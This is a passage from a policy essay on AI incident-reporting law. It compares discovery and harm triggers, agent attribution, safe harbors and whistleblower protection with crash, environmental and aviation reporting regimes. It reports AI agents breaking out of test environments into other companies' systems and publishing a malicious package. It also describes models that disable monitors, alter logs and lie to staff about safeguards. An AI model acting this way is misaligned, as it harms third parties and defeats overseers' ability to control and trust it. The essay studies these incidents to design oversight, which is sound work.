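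In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement counts with reports of specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles getting stuck on the road. A company has less room to argue about whether a car stopped in an intersection than about whether a driver needed to intervene.

### How lawmakers could close the openings

The simplest change is to remove conditions. If California dropped the catastrophic-risk condition and each of the other three remained 80% likely to be met, the chance that an event qualified in the lawyer's example would rise from 41% to 51%. Also dropping the requirement that the deception serve to subvert controls would raise it to 64%. Arnold and Llerena would still require reports of deception and loss of control, but they suggest also covering unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields,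 and failures of safety or security. They argue that because current reports are short, lawmakers could require them for a wide range of events and reserve the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

Their list still leaves the developer to judge what counts as unexpected. A list of observable facts would leave less to argue about. It might require a report when a model:

- used a login that nobody had given it;
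- reached a computer outside its assigned network;
- disabled a monitor or altered a log;
- told staff that a safeguard was running when system records showed that it was off.

Reviewers could check each item without deciding what the model intended. The Hugging Face intrusion would have qualified on the first two items, and so would at least one of Anthropic's.

On August 22, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 with amendments that also describe conduct. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) links the request to the Hugging Face attack. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*, developers would have to watch for behavior that could evade other companies' security controls and compromise confidential information. The proposal would require this monitoring during training and testing,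 and lawmakers could use the same description of conduct to define a reportable event.

Companies can also adapt to lists of reportable facts, as employers do when they choose strips over stitches to close a wound. A developer could give its agents broad permissions so that few logins or network connections counted as unauthorized, which would make the models more dangerous. A list would also miss deceptions its drafters had not foreseen. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by letting an agency update the list, and Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies narrow rulemaking powers of this kind.

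Another remedy is to require a report before anyone classifies the event. Arnold and Llerena object that current laws make a developer establish deception and increased risk before it reports, although officials need the report to establish those things. They suggest that where a full report would interfere with the response, a developer could send a simple notice first and the details later. In the monitor case, the developer might first disclose only that a monitor was off for six hours and that the model had reported it as running. It could explain the event later, and if its explanation changed, as Anthropic's did, the authority would already know the facts.

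An outside inspector could check the events that the developer decided not to report. The developer might keep a list of these events with its reasons, and the inspector could read the transcripts for a random sample. The inspector also needs information from someone other than the company. The Government Accountability Office criticized federal audits of injury logs because inspectors did not always interview the injured workers. Outside inspectors can also take a narrow view, as Snow's office did, so this check works better with a factual list of reportable events than with California's four conditions.

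The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues for keeping mandatory duties narrow. Its members warn one another about threats and weaknesses under a voluntary agreement. If a warning to a competitor could prove that the sender owed the government a report, companies would send fewer warnings. The Forum also expects broad rules to make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and vague rules to lead companies to treat similar events differently. It wants deadlines that leave time to find out what went wrong.

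Broader duties would burden the Forum's members, and its brief doesn't include any measurement of how much a reporting law has deterred sharing. It is still plausible that such laws deter sharing, and lawmakers could address much of this concern by barring regulators from using warnings between companies as evidence of a missed report. The Forum's objection to vague rules is also a reason to use a factual list, and a developer can file a short first notice without knowing the cause.

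Preventing developers from relabeling findings to avoid the duty gives them more reason not to look for misbehavior, unless reporting also becomes less burdensome. A brief, confidential notice of the facts would probably burden a developer less than a formal declaration that its model had deceived it and increased the risk of catastrophe.

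## Duties triggered by harm that outsiders can see

Not knowing about a model's misbehavior protects a developer less when other people hold the evidence. Suppose a law required a developer to report only when its model had injured someone or damaged their property. A developer that caught its model switching off a monitor in a test could fix the problem and have nothing to report. If it didn't look for such problems, the model might later hurt someone, and the victim, the police or a journalist might report the event first.

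In the earlier worked example, a well-enforced duty that began on discovery cut the value of a search from $1.6 million to $0.8 million, which was less than the search cost. A duty triggered by harm instead raises the value slightly above the $1.6 million it has with no duty. Unfixed misbehavior had a 10% chance of costing the company $200 million, and under a harm trigger the company would then also have to make a report that costs it $10 million. This raises the expected loss that the developer avoids by finding the problem early from $20 million to $21 million, so the search is worth 0.08 × $21 million = $1.68 million.

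This assumes that outsiders always notice the harm and trace it to the developer. If they do so only one time in five, and untraced harm costs the company nothing, the avoided loss falls to $4.2 million and the search is worth about $0.34 million. The developer searches only if the chance of tracing exceeds roughly 60%.

A harm trigger also does little to encourage developers to search old records. If a developer finds in last spring's transcripts that its model broke into a company that never noticed, the harm has already happened. The developer must then report it or hide it, just as under a discovery trigger, and could have avoided that choice by not reading the transcripts. A harm trigger gives developers a better incentive to monitor models and catch them before they do damage.

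### The crash-reporting order

American road-safety law has the best-developed example of such a trigger for automated systems. In June 2021 NHTSA, the regulator in the GM case, ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of fully or partly automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect in June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible.

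A company must report a crash within five days of receiving notice of it if the crash happened on a public road, the system was engaged, and at least one of these things resulted:

- someone died;
- someone went to a hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployed;
- a tow truck took a vehicle away (for automated driving systems only).

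Lesser crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000, and sometimes if it doesn't.

The system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without this window, a company could escape the duty if its system handed control back to the driver a second before impact. Failed attempts to switch it on during those 30 seconds also count. A rule for AI agents would need a longer window, because an agent's run may end before anyone is harmed. One of the Claude models in Anthropic's July disclosure published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and the harm depended on when other people's computers installed it.

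The order leaves companies little room to avoid reporting by relabeling an incident. Whether an air bag deployed is easy to establish, and the company doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault. A crash counts even if the vehicle hit nothing, as long as someone alleges that its steering or braking contributed. "Notice" covers information from any source in any form, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts.

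Most of the report is public. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the written narrative, but NHTSA reasons that the rest is the kind of information already widely available from police and crash databases. Reporting an event that outsiders already know about hurts a company less than revealing a secret, so R is probably smaller for visible harms. The maximum penalty for not reporting is $27,874 per violation per day, so the penalty for a single missing report could exceed the $1 million maximum under California's AI law after 36 days.

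### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

The duty still applies only once a company has notice of a crash, so a company that learns of fewer crashes reports fewer. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns readers about this. Robotaxis carry many sensors and tend to send detailed data to their operators. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and many record little about whether driver assistance was on. Their manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention the driver assistance. A manufacturer that gets better data from its cars may therefore report more crashes than a competitor, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

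Companies also don't have to investigate. A manufacturer whose data show that an air bag deployed must report the deployment and update the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to find out whether anyone was hurt.

These rules give a manufacturer some reason to collect less data. NHTSA doesn't claim that any manufacturer has done so, and companies want crash data to improve their software. The published figures can't show whether it has happened, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

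AI developers differ in the same way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record everything the model does, just as a robotaxi operator can record what its cars do. A developer that publishes the model's weights for anyone to download sees almost nothing of what the model does afterwards, so it would report fewer harms even if its model caused more.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

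Cruise could hardly avoid reporting the crash, and it filed a report the next day, as the order then required. But the written narrative ended at the car's first stop and left out the dragging. A second report on October 11 did the same. NHTSA received the first written account of the dragging on November 3.

On the morning of October 3, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They then tried to play the video, but technical difficulties kept the part showing the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day at the agency's request, and NHTSA found the omission by watching it.

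California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the cars, states in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage Cruise showed its officials on October 3 ended at the first stop, and that the department learned of the later movement only from another government agency. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was NHTSA.

The three fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million. Cruise paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record, under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years. California's utilities commission imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024).

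The DMV's response hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. It suspended Cruise's permit on October 24, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Fortune (2024). The omission was only part of the reason for the suspension, since the DMV said both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Still, a regulator that can stop a company's operations can raise H, the expected cost of hiding, far above what these fines could.

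Cruise reported the crash because of the order, but it still chose what to write about it. Its own review later found four more reports, all of low-speed crashes without severe injuries, that needed more detail about the driving system's role. NHTSA could check Cruise's account of the crash because it had the video. An authority that received a short description of an AI incident would need the transcript to check it, since the details a developer most wants to leave out are likely to be about what the model did and why.

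### When nobody notices or nobody knows whose agent it was

A break-in by an AI agent is much easier to miss than a person under a car. Neither of the first two companies Anthropic reached after its July review had noticed one. The Claude models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Companies with weak passwords are probably also worse than average at detecting intruders, so an agent that looks for the easiest target will tend to find a victim that won't report the break-in.

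A victim who notices the harm may still not know that an AI model caused it. PyPI, the public registry where the malicious package appeared, removed it automatically. Anthropic connected the package to Claude only by reading its own transcripts. Claude had signed up for an ordinary email account to create its PyPI account.

Hugging Face detected its intruder but had to wait for OpenAI to identify the agents. According to harmoniousdiscourse, the agents had first compromised a public code-execution service and worked from there, which made the attack harder to trace. They controlled the operation through everyday web services, including pastebins (sites for sharing text) and more than 100 single-use addresses. If OpenAI had not investigated, the hack might have gone unsolved.

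Lawmakers can improve the odds that an incident gets reported by taking reports from many kinds of people. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and found that different parties often hold different information. They cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were being reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. For AI agents, useful witnesses would include the hosting companies, software registries and website operators whose systems an agent passes through. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, but people need some way of knowing that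 an AI agent was involved.

### Marking an agent's actions

Agent attribution means marking an AI agent's actions so that others can trace them to the developer or company running the agent. GovAI's September brief recommends that lawmakers require more reliable attribution, alongside its proposal on preserving data.

A developer could make its agents' activity traceable in several ways. It could route all their internet traffic through published IP addresses, so that a website operator who finds a suspicious login can look up its source. It could digitally sign each request, so that anyone could check the signature against the developer's public key and an impostor couldn't forge it without the private key. Or it could log every outside connection and answer inquiries from victims. Hugging Face, for example, could have sent developers the times and addresses of the attack and asked whether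 any of their agents' connections matched.

Attribution makes outsiders more likely to trace harm to the developer, which raises the value of searching. In the example above, a search was worth $0.34 million when outsiders traced one harm in five. If marking raised that share to four in five, the search would be worth $1.34 million, and the developer would do it. The mark works whether or not anyone at the company has read the transcripts, so unlike a discovery trigger, it doesn't penalize the developer for looking.

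The mark could also give a developer notice. If lawmakers copied NHTSA's definition of notice, the reporting period would begin when the developer received an inquiry from a hacked company that had found the developer's mark, and the developer couldn't avoid the duty to report by not investigating.

A mark works best against accidents. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open, so a signature added by the network equipment would probably have gone out with their traffic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from the computers of another company, a code-execution service, where OpenAI's equipment could no longer add a signature. Investigators would have traced the attack to that service and then had to ask it who had broken in. A model trying to avoid detection might also remove any mark it can control, so the developer should apply the mark outside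 the model's reach.

Developers have commercial reasons to resist marking their agents. Some websites would block marked agents, including those running legitimate errands for customers, so a developer that marked its agents voluntarily would lose business to one that didn't. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered, but it wouldn't affect agents that criminals run on downloaded models.

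### Reporting intrusions that injure no one

Lawmakers can require reports of events that injure no one. NHTSA's order already counts air bag deployments and vehicle towing, which are signs of a serious crash even when no one is hurt. A reporting duty for AI could similarly be triggered by an event outside the company, such as an agent gaining unauthorized access to another party's computer system. The European code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches is close to this.

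The Hugging Face intrusion shows why the injury threshold matters. The agents gained administrator access and read a file containing 136 secret keys, but according to harmoniousdiscourse they ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates its effect. The attack was minor in terms of deaths and property damage but severe in terms of access. The table applies both triggers to the 2026 incidents and to the earlier example of a model that switches off its monitor.

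| Event | Death or injury trigger | Unauthorized access trigger | Outsiders who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Not reportable | Reportable | Hugging Face, which did |
| Claude intrusions found in July | Not reportable | Reportable | The victims, though the two first reached had not |
| Visa applications by a Claude model | Not reportable | Probably not, since the site was public | The State Department |
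| False tip to Philadelphia police | Not reportable | Probably not, for the same reason | The police, who filed it as spam |
| Model switches off a monitor and lies to staff | Not reportable | Not reportable | Nobody |

A reporting duty triggered by unauthorized access gives developers good reason to isolate their tests properly and monitor the tests' network traffic, because preventing an intrusion also prevents the report. Developers would find it harder to relabel an intrusion than an incident in California's deception category, because the victim has its own logs and can contradict their account. They could still dispute whether the access was unauthorized. The third Claude model in the July disclosure took login details from a debugging page that its victim had left exposed to the internet, and a lawyer might claim that reading such a page required no permission.

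A duty triggered by visible harm would also miss most failed attempts. The same model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Only the break-in would trigger the duty, although the scanning also showed that the model was looking for victims far outside its exercise. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. But the developer usually holds the evidence of a near miss. A company that notices a scan has little reason to investigate it, because any public server receives many. A duty to report near misses would therefore again depend largely on whether the developer had looked.

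The largest gap in these duties is deception inside the company. A model that falsifies an experiment, hides mistakes from its supervisors or disables a monitor may never touch an outsider's system. In that case no victim can complain, and marking the agent's internet traffic doesn't help if it sends none. California's deception category was written to catch this behavior early, before a model that its developer cannot trust does serious damage. If only harm triggers a report, the first one the authority receives might be about the disaster itself. To learn of the deception sooner, the authority has to rely on the developer's own records, so the developer needs a reason other than visible harm to read them.

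## Safe harbors for developers that report themselves

A safe harbor reduces a developer's penalties for problems that the developer finds, reports and fixes itself. This gives the developer a reason to read its own records even when no outsider would notice the misbehavior.

In the well-enforced case of the earlier example, the developer stopped searching because reporting cost $10 million, and it would resume if reporting cost less than $7.5 million. Suppose the $10 million consists of a $1 million state fine, $5 million in private lawsuits, and $4 million in delay and lost business. If the state waives only its fine, reporting still costs $9 million, and a search is worth 0.08 × $11 million = $0.88 million, less than the $1 million it costs. If lawmakers also halve the cost of lawsuits, reporting costs $6.5 million, a search is worth $1.08 million, and the developer searches.

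A safe harbor does much less in the weakly enforced case, where hiding cost only $2 million. Even if lawmakers removed the fine and every lawsuit, reporting would still cost $4 million, so the developer would hide what it found.

### What disclosure cost developers in 2026

In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they blamed OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated, and cited a Reuters story based on unnamed sources about how long the company took to notice. They also warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws and could face sanctions if it failed to preserve records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to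 the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, a week after the company's disclosure about federal websites, and sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company thwarted the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the state and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging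 Face hack*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own disclosures. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that it covers incidents OpenAI had started to publish voluntarily. The complaint also uses OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, and the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person misled, as California courts have sometimes done under the same statute.

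The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. One of its officials confirmed this on September 30, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

The table separates the costs that followed from disclosing an incident from those that followed from the incident itself.

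| Consequence | What prompted it | Would silence have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general, Alabama subpoena | The attack on Hugging Face | Only if nobody had traced the attack to OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Unclear, but it predates OpenAI's disclosure | No |
| California's subpoena and lawsuit | The attack, and later incidents that OpenAI and outsiders reported | In part |
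| Press coverage of Anthropic's July intrusions | Anthropic's own report | Probably, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing |
| Federal task force's demand after the visa applications | Anthropic's October post | Probably |

OpenAI's largest legal costs came mostly from an attack that the victim had already reported. California sued only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had broken into other systems. This might mean that coming forward protects a company, but OpenAI's incidents were also larger, and the state accuses it of misleading the public and withholding information.

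A cautious lawyer could still conclude from the case that candid answers can be used against a developer. The figure of 80 was higher than any that OpenAI had published or outside researchers had found, and the state put it in the introduction to its complaint. A safe harbor is meant to protect such answers.

### Which costs a law can remove

A state can most easily waive its own fines. California could promise not to seek SB 53 penalties of up to $1 million from a developer that reports, but this would not have affected the November lawsuit, which rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. To protect developers much, the promise would also have to stop the attorney general from suing under those laws. It still couldn't bind Alabama or the Federal Trade Commission, so only Congress could offer a safe harbor that covered every public authority in the country.

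Lawmakers could also bar private lawsuits over a reported incident, which would remove more of the cost of reporting but leave victims to pay for the damage. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could not have sued OpenAI to recover its cleanup costs.

A narrower protection keeps the report itself out of court. Under the 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, plaintiffs cannot obtain or use the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, but they can still demand the company's ordinary records. With a similar rule for AI, a hacked company could prove its case from the transcripts but couldn't quote the developer's report of what went wrong. Developers could then describe incidents more frankly. The protection works best if reports are also confidential, as they largely are under SB 53, because plaintiffs could use a public report to work out which records to demand.

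### The EPA's Audit Policy

The Environmental Protection Agency has run the best-documented American safe harbor for companies since 1996. Environmental fines have two parts. One recovers what the company saved by not complying, and the other, the "gravity-based" penalty, punishes it. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets out nine conditions under which the agency waives the whole punitive part:

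1. The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
2. No law, permit, court order or settlement required the search that found it.
3. The company reports in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law says so.
4. It reports before a regulator or third party would probably have identified the violation.
5. It repairs any harm and corrects the violation, normally within 60 days.
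6. It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation has not occurred at the facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, did not create an imminent and substantial danger, and did not break an order or settlement.
9. The company cooperates, and does not hide or destroy evidence.

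A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75% reduction. Suppose a company saved $50,000 by not installing a filter and faces a punitive penalty of $200,000. It would owe $250,000 if inspectors caught the violation, $100,000 if an employee happened to notice it and the company reported it, and $50,000 if the company found it in a routine audit and reported it. In practice, the company would probably not owe even the $50,000. According to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*, the agency has tried to recover such savings in less than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures.

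The agency also generally doesn't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the last eight conditions, although it may still recommend prosecuting individuals. The protection doesn't extend to companies whose managers concealed violations or were willfully blind to them. The agency doesn't routinely ask for audit reports to start investigations, which reduces the risk that a firm's own investigation will help the regulator catch it.

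The third condition makes it harder for a company to postpone discovery. The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. For the researcher in the earlier example who posts her finding on March 1, the period would start that day, regardless of what managers decided in April. The agency advises companies in doubt to disclose and let the regulator decide. Under this rule OpenAI would probably have lost protection before the Hugging Face attack, because an internal team had noticed warning signs in late May.

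The second condition requires only that the search be voluntary, so a company can still get credit if the law then requires it to report what it finds. A similar safe harbor could therefore operate alongside California's 15-day reporting duty. But if lawmakers also required developers to search, findings from those searches would earn no protection. The EPA faced a version of this problem and made an exception for audits that are part of a comprehensive environmental management system required by a settlement, because companies might otherwise refuse to agree to such systems.

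Under the fourth condition, OpenAI would not have qualified for safe harbor over the 2026 Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already detected it. Anthropic probably would have qualified for its July findings, because no regulator or victim had pointed to Claude, although a competitor's disclosure had prompted its review.

### What companies disclosed under the policy

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and between 1995 and 2020 nearly 28,000 facilities did so, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. In an EPA survey, 88% of users said they would use the policy again. The survey left out companies that had found violations and not reported them, so it can't show how many the policy failed to persuade.

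*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compares violations that companies reported under the EPA's self-audit policy with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned reporting requirements than emissions. This fits Pfaff and Sanchirico's earlier warning that firms might disclose mild violations as a distraction, but there are other explanations. A missing form is easy to find in an audit and cheap to correct, and a company that finds a leak may repair it without reporting it. The comparison can't show which explanation is right.

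The policy's eighth condition, which denies relief for violations involving serious harm or danger, may also discourage companies from reporting them. The EPA denied relief on this ground fewer than a dozen times in 25 years, including for a release that forced a community to evacuate and for an employee's death. The agency may have been lenient, or companies with serious violations may not have expected protection and so never applied.

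Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. This matches the calculation, in which a lower R produces reports only if H is high enough. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey cited by the EPA, more than 90% of the companies that ran audits said one reason was to find violations before inspectors did, and over half of respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties.

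Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies. A 2010 study by the same researchers found that facilities were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them closely, and less likely when they had poor records. Companies chose whether to disclose, so the ones that did may already have been trying harder to comply.

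This evidence suggests that a safe harbor supplements inspections but can't replace them. This matters now for the EPA, which D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, describe as preferring cooperation and voluntary disclosure to enforcement. If inspections decline, companies will have less reason to disclose, however generous the terms.

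### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation safe harbors mainly protect individuals who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA flight approaching Washington misread an instruction and descended too early, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misread the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but had no good way to tell other airlines.

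The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it analyzes a report, and returns a dated slip to the sender as proof. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the license if:

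- the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

FAA rules also forbid the agency from using reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and more than 90,000 a year by the late 2010s.

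Reporting rose more sharply in Denmark. In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association said on television that controllers kept quiet about near-collisions for fear of punishment. In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that protected controllers and pilots who reported, made the reports confidential and punished those who failed to report. It did not protect sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. According to Peter Nørbjerg, a safety manager at Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, the number of reports rose from 15 the year before to 980 in the first year.

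Danish aviation reports rose 65-fold because the law increased the share of incidents that people reported, not because flying became that much more dangerous. Reports of aircraft that had come closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, and the rest of the 980 concerned lesser events that had seldom been reported before. Similarly, OpenAI had published 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80, and the gap reflects only how much it told each audience.

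A regulator that mistook more reports for more danger would punish the most candid companies. Regulators need a measure of danger that doesn't depend on companies' willingness to report, such as accidents that outsiders see or the results of random inspections. From January 2027, readers of California's yearly totals will also have trouble telling whether a higher number reflects more danger or more reporting.

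The Danish law made reporting mistakes less risky and hiding them more so, and the figures can't show how much each change contributed. The evidence also doesn't transfer directly to AI developers, because a controller who confesses to a mistake mainly needs to keep her job and license, while a developer also fears lawsuits and lost customers. The FAA's separate program for airlines is a closer match. It generally waives fines if the airline reports a violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation and makes a lasting fix.

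Aviation uses separate bodies to receive reports and to punish violations, an arrangement that might be easier to copy. California's two bodies are already separate but may share reports. A rule against using those reports for enforcement would bring the state closer to the NASA system.

### Proposals for AI

An early proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), would reward reporting without removing penalties. When it was written, a federal executive order, since revoked, required developers to give the government information about their most powerful models. The paper proposed that developers report harms, near misses and dangerous capabilities to government, independent experts and other developers. Under its principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information would receive it. Details of how companies build their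 models would go to the government alone.

Access to other developers' findings offsets part of R. If that access were worth $3 million in the well-enforced case, the net cost of reporting would fall to $7 million and the search would be worth $1.04 million, just enough for the developer to go ahead. Access would be worth less to a leading developer that expects to learn little from its competitors.

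*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, and warns against creating "a liability gap". The safe harbors would protect outside auditors who follow established best practices. A developer that reported its own model's deception would need different protection.

GovAI's September brief recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbors to encourage "candid, early reporting", together with mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious incidents. The two mandatory measures would make finding a problem more burdensome for developers, and the safe harbor would help offset that. A pilot should measure more than the number of reports, which will rise if the protection works. Regulators could repeat Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison by checking whether the incidents developers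 report are as serious as those outsiders discover.

California may be moving the other way. In November a panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended wider reporting of AI incidents, a 48-hour deadline for critical ones, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. None of the recommendations listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* would reduce penalties for developers that report. Developers may fear that reporting could lead to a shutdown, although the panel would reserve that power for companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system.

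### Severe harm and trivial reports

Critics of immunity worry that a company that expects forgiveness will do less to prevent harm. The EPA shares some of this concern. It opposes state laws that grant immunity or keep environmental audits secret, because these laws stop authorities from punishing serious violations and hide evidence from people who were harmed. Its own policy waives penalties case by case, and the agency can still act on serious violations.

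In the well-enforced case, however, the developer doesn't search and the authority receives no report, so a state that waives the fine gives up money it would probably never have collected. It loses money only if someone else would have exposed the incident anyway, and the EPA's fourth condition excludes most such cases. Victims can also keep their right to compensation, so the developer still pays for harm it does to others.

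The EPA denies safe harbor protection if a violation "may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment". Copying this exclusion into an AI law could remove protection from most of the deceptions that developers must report in California, because the state's deception category covers only those that materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. An AI safe harbor should exclude cases where outsiders have already been harmed and protect reports of danger caught in time.

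The exclusion for repeat violations raises a similar problem. A company that has fixed a leaking valve can reasonably promise that the valve won't leak again, but a developer may find the same kind of deception in several models before it understands the cause. If one report disqualified it from protection for three years, it would have less reason to look for the next case. Lawmakers could instead withdraw protection from a developer that fails to make the repairs it promised. Protection should also end if managers knew of the danger and continued anyway.

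Companies might also send the authority too many minor reports in order to look cooperative. EPA records partly support this objection. The agency's online portal received about 545 disclosures a year, and more than half involved the right-to-know law, which requires companies to report the chemicals they store or release. In a 2015 notice, the EPA acknowledged that the number of disclosures had "taxed the Agency's ability" to resolve them promptly, and it moved routine cases to an automated system.

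Some of these reports matter more than they appear to, since fire departments use the chemical inventories to prepare for emergencies. An AI authority could also process minor reports automatically. The greater risk is that a company could report minor violations to draw scrutiny away from something worse, since Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that disclosed. The authority can prevent this by continuing to inspect companies that report and by limiting protection to the event described. A developer that had reported ten mislabeled log files would then still face the full penalty for a deception it did not report.

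## Whistleblowers

An employee who knows that a developer has hidden a finding can expose it even if no outsider has noticed anything wrong. A law that protects whistleblowers therefore raises H, the expected cost of hiding. But employees can disclose a model's misbehavior only if someone in the company has found it, so a developer can protect itself by letting fewer people see what it finds, or by not searching.

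### How protection can discourage a search

Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden finding has a 2% chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one discloses it is about 6% if three people know and about 18% if ten know. In the earlier example, searching wasn't worthwhile if the developer would have to report what it found. If it could hide the finding instead, and exposure would cost $100 million, searching was worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below 7.5%. The developer would therefore search and hide what it found if only three people had to know, but it wouldn't search if a fourth did.

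If a new law protected whistleblowers well enough to double each person's chance of speaking out, to 4%, two people who knew about the misbehavior would create a 7.8% chance of exposure. The developer would then search only if one person could do all the work. Reviewing millions of transcripts usually takes someone to run the monitor, reviewers to read what it flags, and engineers to fix the model, so the developer would not search and the misbehavior would continue.

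A developer that still wants to look for misbehavior can restrict who sees the results. If the law doubles each person's chance of speaking out from 2% to 4%, the company can roughly cancel the effect by cutting the group from ten people to five. It might let only a small team open transcripts, or send the monitor's flags to outside lawyers. Fewer people would then know enough to fix the problem.

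If a safe harbor cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, the developer would search in all of these cases. Under the old law it would report its findings once three people knew about them, and under the new law once two did.

### California's protection

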